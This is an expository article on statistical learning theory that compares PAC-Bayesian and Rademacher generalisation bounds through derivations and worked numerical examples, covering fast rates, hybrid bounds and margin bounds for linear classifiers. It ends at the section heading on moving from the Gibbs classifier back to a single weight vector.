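# PAC-Bayesian and Rademacher generalisation bounds: why they often agree and when they diverge

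## What do the two kinds of analysis guarantee?

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on how often a trained model will err on data it has not seen. It combines the model's error on its training data with a measure of how much freedom the training procedure had to fit that data. Rademacher bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a whole class of models can fit random noise. PAC-Bayes bounds measure how far training has moved a probability distribution over models from a starting distribution chosen beforehand. The two approaches often lead to the same bound, though in some known cases only one gives a useful number.

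### The setting

A learner has a sample of m training examples, each an input with its correct label. Both theories assume that the examples are independent draws from an unknown distribution and that future examples will come from it too. A predictor h is a function from inputs to labels. A loss function scores each prediction between 0 and 1; in classification the usual loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. The true error L(h), which nobody can observe, is the average loss over the distribution. The training error L̂(h) is the average loss over the m examples. The generalisation gap is L(h) − L̂(h).

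For a predictor that someone fixed before seeing the sample, the gap is easy to control. The training error is then an average of m independent numbers whose expected value is L(h), and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, gives with probability at least 1 − δ:

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

Here δ is the failure probability, the chance of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that the inequality fails. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the added term is 0.012.

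Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies once the learner uses the sample to choose h, as Alquier (2024) points out in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*. Suppose the labels are coin tosses and the learner has a million predictors that each guess at random, so every predictor has a true error of 0.5. On 10,000 examples, their training errors vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.005. The lowest of the million is on average about 0.476, nearly five standard deviations below 0.5. A learner that picks the predictor with the lowest training error will therefore report an error about 0.024 below the true one. That gap is twice what the inequality allowed, and all of it comes from the search. A valid bound for a learned predictor therefore needs a term for the extent of the search.

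### Rademacher complexity

The Rademacher approach bounds the largest gap between training and true error across all predictors in a class. If the bound is small, the two errors are close for every predictor, a property called uniform convergence, and therefore for whichever one the learner selects.

Take the sample and toss a fair coin for each example, to get random signs σ₁, …, σₘ, each +1 or −1. Write ℓᵢ(h) for the loss of h on example i. The empirical Rademacher complexity of the class is the best correlation with these signs that any predictor's losses achieve, averaged over the coin tosses:

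R̂ = E_σ [ max over h of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ(h) ]

The Rademacher complexity R is the average of R̂ over samples. A class with a single predictor has R = 0, because random signs cancel on average. A class that can produce any pattern of right and wrong answers always contains a predictor that errs exactly where the sign is +1. Such a class has R = 1/2, the largest possible value for losses between 0 and 1.

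The standard theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + 2R + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

*On the Complexity of Linear Prediction* (Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, 2008) states a version of the bound for predictors that output a real-valued score. In this version, R is computed from the scores instead of the losses, and the bound includes a factor for how steeply the loss can change with the score.

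The proof first shows that the largest gap in the class is close to its mean, then bounds that mean. Replacing one training example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m, so McDiarmid's inequality, which covers functions that no single input can change much, gives the last term of the bound. To bound the mean, the proof replaces the true error with the average loss on a second sample of m examples. The two samples are interchangeable, so randomly swapping their i-th examples doesn't change the mean. Each swap flips the sign of a difference in loss, so random swaps amount to random signs. Splitting each difference into its two parts then bounds the mean by 2R.

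Since R depends on the unknown distribution, a bound that someone can compute needs R̂ instead. The substitution has a cost: in the version that *A Refined Generalization Analysis for Extreme Multi-class Supervised Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) derives, the last term grows to 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)). Even R̂ is seldom easy to get. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) showed in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* that one sample and one set of random signs are enough for a good estimate, but the estimate requires finding the function in the class that fits the signs best, which is hard for most classes of interest. Analysts therefore usually bound R by a formula, for instance one in the size of the weights. (Constants vary between papers. Bartlett and Mendelson's own definition has an extra factor of 2 and an absolute value.)

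Rademacher complexity also bounds the largest gap between training error and true error from below, up to constants and a term of order √(ln(1/δ)/m), a result that *A Moment-Matching Approach to Testable Learning* (2022) relies on. A large R therefore means that some predictor in the class has a training error far from its true error, though it need not be the predictor that training found.

### PAC-Bayes

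PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", Leslie Valiant's 1984 phrase for guarantees that hold up to some accuracy with probability 1 − δ. PAC-Bayes bounds give such guarantees for distributions over predictors. The analyst fixes a distribution P, the prior, before seeing the sample, and the learner chooses another distribution Q, the posterior, after seeing it. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not come from Bayes' rule, and P need not reflect anyone's beliefs. The bound holds for any such prior, though a poor choice makes it larger.

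A Gibbs classifier draws a fresh predictor from Q each time it makes a prediction. Its true error L(Q) is the average of L(h) over Q, and its training error L̂(Q) is the corresponding average of L̂(h). The cost of learning enters through the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(Q||P) = E_{h drawn from Q} [ ln( Q(h) / P(h) ) ]

The divergence is zero when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on predictors that P gave little probability. If P and Q are Gaussian distributions over weight vectors, both with variance σ² in every direction, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². Maurer, in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004), interprets it as the information gained in specialising from P to Q. This information normally comes from the sample.

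For m of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / (2m) )

Maurer's proof starts from a single fixed predictor. Let kl(p, q) be the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities p and q. Maurer shows that the expected value of exp(m · kl(L̂(h), L(h))) is at most 2√m. Averaging over predictors drawn from P preserves this, because P does not depend on the sample. Moving from an average over P to an average over Q costs KL(Q||P) in the exponent, and Markov's inequality converts the statement about expectations into one that holds with probability 1 − δ:

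kl( L̂(Q), L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q||P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m

The square-root form follows because kl(p, q) is at least 2(p − q)². This inequality is loose when the training error is close to zero.

The PAC-Bayesian guarantee applies to a randomised predictor. If the prior is spread continuously over weight vectors, any single vector has prior probability zero, so a posterior Q that puts all its mass on one vector has infinite divergence from the prior. Q must therefore keep some spread. A guarantee for the single network that training produced needs a further argument, known as derandomisation.

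| | Rademacher complexity | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Holds simultaneously for | every predictor in the class | every posterior over predictors |
| Choice to make before seeing the sample | the class | the prior |
| Error under the bound | that of each single predictor | the average error of the Gibbs classifier |
| Quantities behind the added term | richness of the whole class on this data distribution; m; δ | divergence of this posterior from the prior; m; δ |

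The last row matters most in practice. In the Rademacher theorem, the added term is the same for every predictor in the class, however simple or contrived. An analyst who wants a smaller term for simple predictors has to divide the class into smaller classes beforehand and bound each one. In PAC-Bayes, the term already varies with the posterior, but it can be small only if the prior happened to favour the region where training ended up.

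### Origins

Both methods began as alternatives to the bounds of Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. Those bounds use the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way, and do not depend on the data distribution. John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson published a PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator in 1997. McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds, for finite or countable sets of predictors, and *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (1999) extended them to general sets. Maurer later tightened the logarithmic term from ln(2m) to ln(2√m). Sums with random signs were already a standard tool in probability theory when Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko brought them into learning theory around 2000. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002) gave general risk bounds in terms of Rademacher complexity, with rules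 for computing the complexity of a large class from that of simpler ones.

### A finite class, bounded both ways

Let a class contain N = 1,000,000 predictors, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of N is 13.8.

For the Rademacher bound, Massart's lemma gives an estimate of R. In the version in *Generalization Bounds with Data-dependent Fractal Dimensions* (2023), the Rademacher complexity of N vectors with m entries each is at most the length of the longest vector times √(2 ln N)/m. Here each vector lists m losses between 0 and 1, so its length is at most √m, and R is at most √(2 ln N / m), or 0.053. Doubling that and adding the confidence term of 0.012 gives a bound of about 0.12 on the gap.

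For PAC-Bayes, the prior can give each predictor probability one in a million, and the posterior can put all its mass on the predictor that training selected. The Gibbs classifier is then that predictor, and KL(Q||P) is ln N. Adding ln(2√m/δ), which is 8.3, and dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0011, whose square root is about 0.033.

Both figures grow with the square root of ln N over m. If N rises to 10¹², the Rademacher bound goes from 0.12 to 0.16 and the PAC-Bayes bound from 0.033 to 0.042. The rest of the difference is in the constants, and two factors account for most of it. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss leaves R unchanged, because a constant multiplied by random signs averages to zero, but it halves the length of the vectors, which lowers the Rademacher figure to 0.065. The imaginary second sample adds a further factor of 2 to the leading term.

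The union bound, an older and cruder method, does slightly better than either. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to each predictor and adds up the million failure probabilities, which gives 0.029. Without further assumptions, this can be improved only slightly. In the coin-tossing example, the winner's gap exceeds 0.027 in one sample out of twenty, so no valid bound that depends only on N, m and δ can be lower than 0.027.

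The newer methods can account for structure that a count of predictors misses. Suppose the million predictors consist of 1,000 groups of 1,000 identical copies. In the Rademacher analysis, duplicates cannot improve the best fit to random signs, so Massart's lemma applies with N = 1,000. In PAC-Bayes, the learner can spread the posterior evenly over the selected group without changing its training error, which reduces the divergence to ln 1,000. In both analyses, the logarithmic term falls from 13.8 to 6.9.

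PAC-Bayes can also use a non-uniform prior. The bound on the gap is then 0.025 for a selected predictor with prior probability one in a hundred, and 0.038 for one with prior probability one in a billion. If the selected predictor makes no training errors, the kl form of the theorem limits its true error to 0.0022 instead of 0.033. This is a fast rate, meaning that the gap shrinks like 1/m. Rademacher theory reaches similar rates only with "localised" versions of R. The resemblance between the methods extends beyond finite classes, since Kakade and colleagues obtained a PAC-Bayes theorem as a corollary of a Rademacher bound.

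### Vacuous bounds, and bounds that only follow the trend

The same arithmetic gives much weaker bounds for neural networks. Alquier considers a small network with 10,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, whose weights are each +1 or −1. There are 2 to the power 1,000,100 such networks. With 10,000 examples, a uniform prior and zero training error, the formula bounds the true error by about 5.9 (the tutorial prints 13.58, which does not follow from its formula). This bound is vacuous, as is any bound of 1 or more on an error rate, because an error rate can never exceed 1.

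A hundred times as much data would bring the bound down to 0.59. That is no longer vacuous, but random guessing has an error of 0.5 on a problem with two equally common classes. A bound at or above the error of guessing is uninformative, which is a weaker failing than being vacuous but still makes it useless as a certificate. Non-vacuous bounds for practical deep networks arrived only in 2017, through PAC-Bayes.

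*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven desiderata for a bound, and only one is numerical closeness to the true error. Four require the bound to rise and fall with the true error as data difficulty, sample size, architecture or optimisation algorithm changes. The other two require it to be rigorous and efficient to compute.

A bound can be close to the true error without tracking how that error varies, or the reverse. A bound that drops from 40 to 20 when the sample quadruples shrinks at exactly the one-over-root-m rate that theory predicts, but it is too large to guarantee anything. It may still help to explain why more data reduces error. A bound of 0.3 on each of two networks whose true errors are 0.02 and 0.2 is valid for both, but it doesn't help in choosing between them. According to Valle-Pérez and Louis, which property matters more depends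 on the application. Someone searching for a good architecture needs the bound to rank networks correctly, and can accept a value that is far too large.

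## Why can one proof be turned into the other?

The loss of a Gibbs classifier is an average over the posterior, so it is linear in the posterior. For example, if Q is an equal mixture of two posteriors, its loss is the mean of theirs. Kakade and colleagues observed in 2008 that this makes a Gibbs classifier a kind of linear predictor. The posterior acts as the weight vector, and the list of every predictor's loss on an example acts as the input. Rademacher theory already had sharp bounds for linear predictors whose weights satisfy a convex constraint. An upper limit on KL(Q||P) is such a constraint, so a PAC-Bayes theorem follows from these bounds in about a page.

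In *Fast-rate PAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds via Shifted Rademacher Processes*, Yang, Sun and Roy (2019) describe the research on the two kinds of bound as essentially disjoint, except for the 2008 result. They say that result was relatively unknown even among PAC-Bayes researchers.

### From a Rademacher bound to a PAC-Bayes theorem

Fix a prior P and a number κ before seeing the sample, and take the class of all posteriors Q with KL(Q||P) ≤ κ. Treat each posterior as one predictor, whose loss on example i is the average of ℓᵢ(h) over Q. These losses lie between 0 and 1, so the standard Rademacher theorem applies. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior in the class satisfies

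L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + 2R_κ + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

where R_κ is the Rademacher complexity of this class of posteriors. The rest of the proof bounds R_κ.

Toss the signs, and write U(h) = Σᵢ σᵢ ℓᵢ(h) for the match between the signs and the losses of predictor h. Because losses are linear in Q, a posterior's own match is the average of U(h) over Q. The posterior that fits the signs best will put as much probability as the KL limit allows on predictors that happen to match them. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality limits how far this can go. For any λ > 0,

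λ · E_Q[ U(h) ] ≤ KL(Q||P) + ln E_P[ exp(λU(h)) ]

Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, explains why the inequality holds. The difference between the two sides is the KL divergence from Q to the distribution that reweights P in proportion to exp(λU(h)). A KL divergence is never negative, and this one is zero when Q is that reweighted distribution, which makes the two sides equal.

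On the right-hand side, Q appears only in the KL term, which is at most κ. The maximum over posteriors has therefore disappeared, and an average over the prior has replaced it:

R_κ ≤ κ/(λm) + (1/(λm)) · E[ ln E_P[ exp(λU(h)) ] ]

The outer expectation runs over samples and signs. The logarithm is concave, so moving the expectation over signs inside it can only raise the bound. For a single predictor the signs are independent, and the expected value of exp(λU(h)) is the product of the m factors cosh(λℓᵢ(h)). Each factor is at most exp(λ²/2), because the losses are at most 1. (This is a case of Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds such exponential averages for any variable with mean zero and a limited range.) The product is at most exp(mλ²/2), which leaves

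R_κ ≤ κ/(λm) + λ/2

A small λ inflates the first term and a large λ the second. The best choice is λ = √(2κ/m), and it gives

R_κ ≤ √(2κ/m)

Foster, Kale and colleagues took these steps in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (2019). The 2008 paper reached the same figure through strong convexity. The KL divergence curves upward fast enough that its convex dual, the logarithm in the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, can grow only slowly as the signed losses accumulate. Kakade presents this as a general recipe in his lecture notes, *Rademacher Averages, Linear Prediction, and Convex Duality*. Limiting the length of the weight vector gives the familiar norm bound for linear classifiers, and limiting the KL divergence gives the bound above. *Generalization Bounds via Convex Analysis* (2022) extends the recipe to other strongly convex measures of how much the learned predictor depends on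 the sample. With the KL divergence as the measure, it obtains a bound in terms of mutual information, the average number of nats that the learned predictor carries about the sample.

As a check on the formula, suppose P is uniform over a finite class of N predictors. Every posterior then has a KL divergence from P of at most ln N. Setting κ = ln N therefore admits all posteriors, including those that put all their mass on one predictor, and the formula gives √(2 ln N / m). Massart's lemma gave the same value for the class of a million predictors.

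One problem remains. The analyst has to fix κ in advance, but learns the divergence of the posterior only after training. A union bound solves this. Apply the result at κ = 2, 4, 8 and so on, divide δ among these values, and use for each posterior the smallest κ that covers it. Rounding up at most doubles the divergence (once it is above 2), so the main term 2√(2κ/m) becomes at most 4√(KL/m). Dividing δ costs a little more, and an extra 0.5√(KL/m) is enough to cover it. This gives the theorem of Kakade and colleagues, which holds for all posteriors at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

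L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + 4.5 √( max{KL(Q||P), 2} / m ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

The bound from Foster and colleagues has 4.61 in place of 4.5, and 1 in place of 2 inside the maximum. Its leading term is smaller only when the divergence is below about 1.9, which is rare for a model that has learned a lot, though they call their constants more favourable.

### The cost in constants

The direct PAC-Bayes proof also uses the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, but applies it to the generalisation gap of each predictor without introducing random signs. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma bounds the expected value of exp(λ(L(h) − L̂(h))) by exp(λ²/(8m)). Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024) spell out this step in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*. For a fixed κ, the main term of the resulting bound is √(κ/(2m)). The main term from the Rademacher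 route is 2√(2κ/m), which is exactly four times as large.

A factor of 2 is avoidable here, as it was for the finite class. Subtracting 1/2 from every loss first replaces exp(λ²/2) with exp(λ²/8), so R_κ is at most √(κ/(2m)) and the ratio falls from 4 to 2. The remaining factor of 2 comes from the second sample. The proof of the 2008 theorem omits the subtraction, and the union over κ increases the constant further, so the final constant is about 6.4 times that of the direct proof.

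In return, the theorem has no term in ln m, whereas Maurer's version has ln(2√m/δ) under the square root. Kakade and colleagues note that this makes their bound sharper for a fixed posterior and a large enough sample, and say that they made little attempt to optimise the constants. For δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 2, their bound is smaller only when m passes roughly 10⁹⁵. In the example with a million predictors and 10,000 training examples, it limits the gap to 0.18, against 0.033 for the direct bound.

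Foster and colleagues use the derivation to question the benefit of derandomised PAC-Bayes bounds. They argue that Rademacher theory gives finer bounds for single predictors and even gives finer PAC-Bayes bounds than the existing ones. These bounds are finer in their dependence on m, but that is a poor guide to their numerical values at any practical sample size. For linear predictors with a smooth multi-class loss, the derandomised bound in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) is tighter than a Rademacher bound for the same class when the limit on the size of the weights is moderate, and comparable when the limit is larger.

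### Two restrictions on the same set of averages

The derivation shows that limiting KL divergence also limits Rademacher complexity, but this does not mean the two theories cover the same predictors. Under a continuous prior, a distribution concentrated on a single weight vector has infinite KL divergence, so the class KL(Q||P) ≤ κ excludes it for every finite κ. The Rademacher bound on that class therefore applies only to averages over weight vectors.

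In the other direction, a Rademacher bound on a class of predictors covers every posterior over that class, however far it diverges from any prior. The gap of a Gibbs classifier is the average of its predictors' gaps, and an average never exceeds the maximum. If no predictor in the class has a gap above 0.05, then no Gibbs classifier that draws from the class does either. A class of simple threshold rules can have small complexity, so a posterior over it can have a good guarantee even when its KL divergence from the prior is large.

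These two facts suggest the following comparison, which is a deduction from them and not a theorem in the 2008 paper. Each probability distribution over the predictors under consideration defines an averaged predictor, and no useful guarantee can cover all these distributions if the predictors are rich enough. A Rademacher analysis requires a distribution to put all its probability inside the chosen class, but lets it concentrate on a single predictor there. A PAC-Bayes analysis limits how far a distribution may concentrate relative to the prior. The distribution can put all its probability on any region to which the prior gives positive probability p, but its divergence from the prior is then at least ln(1/p).

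Neither restriction implies the other. If the predictors can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers on the sample, the class as a whole has R = 1/2 and its Rademacher bound is vacuous. Yet when m is 10,000, the posteriors over the same predictors whose divergence from the prior is at most 10 have a complexity of at most 0.045. Some predictors match the random signs perfectly, but the prior gives them so little probability that no posterior within the divergence limit can put much weight on them. For a finite class of N predictors with a uniform prior and κ = ln N, the two restrictions allow the same distributions.

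A Rademacher bound can also be derived from PAC-Bayes, but this direction establishes less. *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures* (2024) starts from a PAC-Bayes theorem that allows an arbitrary complexity measure, and chooses the measure so that the theorem gives a bound in terms of Rademacher complexity. The derivation assumes that a uniform convergence bound holds, so it shows that the framework can accommodate Rademacher bounds but doesn't prove them independently.

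### Fast rates

All the bounds in the derivation shrink like one over the square root of m. PAC-Bayes theory can do better when the training error is small, and Catoni's bound is one of the main ways. For any constant C > 0 fixed in advance, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

L(Q) ≤ [ 1 − exp( −C·L̂(Q) − (KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ))/m ) ] / ( 1 − exp(−C) )

Catoni's proof follows the direct route but keeps the exact exponential average of a 0-or-1 variable, where the usual proof substitutes Hoeffding's approximation. That approximation treats every loss as if it varied as much as a fair coin. The losses of a predictor that errs on 1% of examples vary far less, and the exact formula accounts for this.

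When the training error is zero, Catoni's bound is tightest as C tends to infinity, where it becomes 1 − exp(−(KL + ln(1/δ))/m). When the exponent is small, this is nearly (KL + ln(1/δ))/m, so the rate is 1/m. The small-kl form of the theorem, which bounds kl(L̂(Q), L(Q)) and implies the square-root form, gives the same expression because kl(0, L) = −ln(1 − L). The two bounds also match when the training error is positive and C is chosen optimally, and in both cases they differ only in their logarithmic terms. Maurer's version of the small-kl bound contains ln(2√m/δ), while Catoni's bound either fixes C in advance or includes a small extra term for searching over a grid of values.

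The table gives the resulting bounds on the true error when KL/m is 0.09. It leaves out the terms in δ and ln m.

| Training error | Square-root form | Small-kl form | Catoni's bound with C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.212 | 0.086 | 0.136 |
| 0.01 | 0.222 | 0.118 | 0.151 |
| 0.1 | 0.312 | 0.271 | 0.274 |
| 0.5 | 0.712 | 0.703 | 0.705 |

The small-kl form is less than half the square-root form at zero training error, but the two are nearly the same when the training error is near 0.5. The 2008 theorem adds 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.35 to the training error here, so its bound is greater than 1, and therefore vacuous, in every row.

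The Rademacher derivation would not give a fast rate even with better constants. One obstacle is McDiarmid's inequality, which uses only the fact that replacing an example changes the largest gap by at most 1/m. This holds whether the predictors' errors are near zero or near one half, so the term √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) stays in the bound even when the complexity is zero.

The other obstacle is that the complexity is a maximum over the whole class, including bad predictors. Consider two predictors, one always right and one always wrong. A learner that picks the one with fewer training errors needs only one example to reach a true error of zero. But the wrong predictor's losses are all 1, so its correlation with the random signs is their average, and the Rademacher complexity of the pair is about 0.4/√m. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the standard Rademacher theorem bounds the learner's error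 by 0.020, while the small-kl form, with a prior of one half on each predictor, bounds it by 0.0009.

Yang and colleagues removed both obstacles. They bound the largest value of L(Q) − (1 + c)L̂(Q), with c > 0 fixed, instead of the largest gap. When they introduce the second sample, the extra c·L̂(Q) becomes a penalty on errors in both samples. The random signs then become shifted signs, σᵢ − k, where k > 0 depends on c. A posterior can still match the signs by making errors in the right places, but each error now carries an average penalty of k. They also compare the probabilities of large deviations without going through the mean, so they don't need McDiarmid's inequality.

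The effect on the rate is visible in the exponential average. A correct prediction contributes a factor of 1, and an error contributes exp(−λk)·cosh(λ). This is at most 1 provided that ln cosh(λ) ≤ λk, which holds for λ up to about 2k when k is small. The term λ/2 in the earlier bound on R_κ came from factors above 1, so it vanishes. Only κ/(λm) is left, and λ no longer has to shrink as the sample grows. With λ constant, the bound is of order κ/m. A union over κ as before recovers Catoni's rate, up to constants:

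L(Q) ≤ (1 + c)·L̂(Q) + C₁·KL(Q||P)/m + C₂·ln(1/δ)/m + C₃/m

Without the shift, k is zero and no positive λ satisfies the condition, so the proof only works with the inflated training error. If the training error is 0.1 and c is 0.5, this inflation keeps the bound at least 0.05 above the training error, however large the sample is. Catoni's bound with a fixed C has the same limitation.

Yang and colleagues also used this method to derive a bound for which they had no direct PAC-Bayes proof. It replaces c·L̂(Q) with a term for "flatness", which measures how much the predictors drawn from Q disagree with one another on the training examples. If they all make the same mistakes, most of the inflation disappears, and the rate is close to 1/m even when the training error is nonzero. The bound's large constants are a serious weakness. The multiplier of KL/m is always above 96, so KL/m has to be near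 0.01 or lower for the bound to be informative. Their preliminary experiments also suggest that posteriors found by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound are not flat in this sense.

Rademacher theory has its own route to fast rates, local Rademacher complexity, which Bartlett, Olivier Bousquet and Mendelson developed in a 2005 paper. It measures the complexity of only those predictors whose error or variance is below some level r. In the example with two predictors, a small r leaves only the perfect one, and the complexity is zero. In a typical class with d parameters, the complexity of the predictors with error up to r is of order √(rd/m). Setting this equal to r gives r = d/m, which is a fast rate. The proof replaces McDiarmid's inequality with one that takes variance into account.

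Catoni localises PAC-Bayes bounds by using a prior that favours predictors with low true error. Nobody can compute that prior, but Catoni shows how to bound the divergence from it using the sample. Catoni says such refinements mostly help asymptotically, and advises practitioners with complex models and limited data to try the simplest bounds first.

### Bounds that contain both quantities

If the two theories restrict the same set in different ways, a bound might use both restrictions at once. Recent work has produced several such bounds. Beck, Ochs and Fadili (2026), in *Optimal Transport PAC-Bayes Bounds*, replace the KL divergence with total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It lies between 0 and 1 and is never infinite. Their bound, which holds for all posteriors with probability at least 1 − δ, multiplies it by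 a Rademacher term:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( u²·TV(Q,P) + ln(2m/δ)/(2(m−1)) ), with u = 2R + √( ln(4/δ)/(2m) )

Here R is the complexity of the whole class of predictors, and u is a uniform convergence bound on the gap. A single predictor has a total variation distance of 1 from any continuous prior, so the theorem covers it, but the resulting bound is slightly worse than u alone. The theorem recovers a guarantee for single predictors only because the Rademacher restriction provides one.

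Total variation also approaches 1 quickly. Two Gaussians with the same spread and centres five standard deviations apart have a total variation of 0.99 and a KL divergence of only 12.5. For this pair, with 10,000 examples, δ = 0.05 and R = 0.05, the new bound limits the gap to 0.117, the plain Rademacher bound to 0.112 and the KL bound to 0.032. The combination seems most useful when R is small and the divergence is very large or infinite.

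Beck and colleagues tested a related version, which uses the VC dimension in place of R, on the task of distinguishing handwritten 3s from 5s. They moved the centre of a Gaussian posterior in steps from the prior's centre towards the trained weights and beyond. The KL bound was tighter for the first 80% of the way. After that the alternatives were tighter, because the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance from the prior's centre. The theorem leaves a constant in the VC term unspecified, so the point where the alternatives become tighter depends on the value assumed for it.

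They also derive bounds from Wasserstein distances, which measure how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. These bounds require a limit on how quickly the gap changes between neighbouring predictors. The general version obtains this limit through chaining, which approximates the class by finer and finer finite sets and adds up the complexity at each scale. This makes the rate slower, with the transport term shrinking only like one over the fourth root of m.

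Dupuis and colleagues combine the two theories by a different construction. They let the learner choose a whole set of predictors at random, for instance all the weight vectors that a training run passes through, and they define the prior and the posterior over such sets. Let G(W) be the largest gap in a set W and R̂(W) its empirical Rademacher complexity. For any fixed λ > 0 and losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

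E_Q[ G(W) ] ≤ 2·E_Q[ R̂(W) ] + ( KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + 9λ/(8m)

The divergence accounts for the choice of the set, and the Rademacher complexity accounts for the choice of a predictor within it. If every set contains one predictor, the complexity is zero and a PAC-Bayes bound remains, while fixing the set in advance makes the divergence zero and leaves a Rademacher bound.

The ordinary Rademacher proof fails for a set that depends on the sample, because swapping an example with one from the second sample would also change the set. Foster and colleagues handled data-dependent sets by assuming stability, meaning that replacing one example changes the set only slightly. They sketched an extension to priors computed from the training sample, but left the complexity calculation to the reader. Five years later, Dupuis and colleagues removed the stability assumption by carrying out the swap for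 sets drawn from the prior, which do not depend on the sample, and then using the Donsker–Varadhan inequality to move to the posterior.

The constants are worse here too. Even with the best λ, the term containing the divergence is three times as large as in the direct PAC-Bayes bound, and in a version that adapts to the divergence after training it is six times as large. But the theorem gives guarantees that neither older form provides on its own. For gradient descent with added Gaussian noise, it bounds the average, over the noise, of the largest gap during the whole training run, so it still holds if someone looks at the data before deciding when to stop. It also improves the rate of the group's earlier bounds, which used the fractal dimension of the training path, from one over the cube root of m to one over the square root.

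## How do both reach the same bound for linear classifiers?

A linear classifier scores an input x by a weighted sum of its features, ⟨w, x⟩, where w is the weight vector. It predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. The margin on an example with correct label y is y⟨w, x⟩, which is positive when the prediction is correct. Suppose w has length at most W, every input has length at most X, and most of the m training examples have a margin of at least γ. Both theories bound the generalisation gap by a quantity of order XW/(γ√m), though the PAC-Bayes version has an extra factor of √(ln m).

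This bound does not include the number of features, so it can help explain why support vector machines, which are trained to have a large margin, work in feature spaces of very high or infinite dimension.

The worked example below uses W = 10, X = 1, γ = 1, m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, and every training example has a margin of at least 1. W, X and γ matter only through the ratio XW/γ, because doubling all the weights also doubles all the margins.

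### The Rademacher proof

We first bound the complexity of the scores. For a given set of random signs, the best-matching weight vector of length W points in the direction of Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, and its match is W/m times the length of that sum. The cross terms average to zero, so the squared length of the sum is on average Σᵢ ‖xᵢ‖², which is at most mX². The complexity of the scores is therefore at most XW/√m, or 0.045 in the example.

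The second step goes from scores to errors. A tiny change in a score near zero can turn a correct prediction into a mistake, so a bound on the complexity of the scores doesn't directly bound the complexity of the errors. The ramp loss gets around this. It is 1 for margins of zero or less, 0 for margins of γ or more, and a straight line in between. It is never smaller than the 0-or-1 loss, and its slope is at most 1/γ. By a standard contraction lemma, the complexity of the ramp losses is at most 1/γ times that of the scores. Writing L̂_γ(w) for the fraction of training examples with a margin below γ, the standard Rademacher theorem gives

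L(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + 2XW/(γ√m) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

This comes to 0.095 in the example, but only for an analyst who fixed γ before seeing the data. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's theorem covers every γ at once. Its proof applies the bound to a sequence of margins, each half the one before, and rounds the observed γ down to the next margin in the sequence. Rounding at most doubles the main term. In the version that Kakade and colleagues prove,

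L(w) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + 4XW/(γ√m) + √( ln(log₂(4XW/γ)) / m ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

The three added terms are 0.179, 0.006 and 0.005, so the true error is at most 0.19. Much of the constant 4 comes from using a convenient sequence of margins. If each margin is instead the previous one divided by 1.1, the same argument gives a bound of about 0.11.

### The PAC-Bayes proof

The PAC-Bayes version dates from 2002, when *PAC-Bayes & Margins* (Langford and Shawe-Taylor) showed that whenever the margin is large, some Gibbs classifier has both few training errors and a small divergence. The posterior in that paper was a Gaussian truncated in the direction of w. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) simplified it to an ordinary Gaussian shifted away from the origin, and the proof below follows that version.

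Let the prior be a Gaussian centred at the origin with variance σ² in every direction, and let the posterior be the same Gaussian centred at w. The divergence is then at most W²/(2σ²).

A weight vector drawn from the posterior gives an input x the score ⟨w, x⟩ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ‖x‖, which is at most σX. An example with a margin of at least γ changes sides only if the noise exceeds γ in the wrong direction. The probability of this is at most exp(−γ²/(2σ²X²)). Setting σ = γ/(X√(2 ln m)) makes it 1/m, and the divergence becomes X²W² ln m/γ². The square-root form of the theorem gives

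L(Q) ≤ L̂_γ(w) + 1/m + √( ( X²W² ln m/γ² + ln(2√m/δ) ) / (2m) )

In the example σ is 0.215, the divergence is 1,082 and the Gibbs classifier's true error is at most 0.104.

The prior here depends on γ, which the analyst may learn only after training. This dependence is harmless for linear classifiers because rescaling a weight vector does not change its predictions. Dividing all weights by σ turns each of these priors into the same standard Gaussian and moves the centre of the posterior to w/σ. Langford's theorem therefore holds simultaneously for every w and every σ, so the proof does not need a sequence of margins.

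### From the Gibbs classifier back to w

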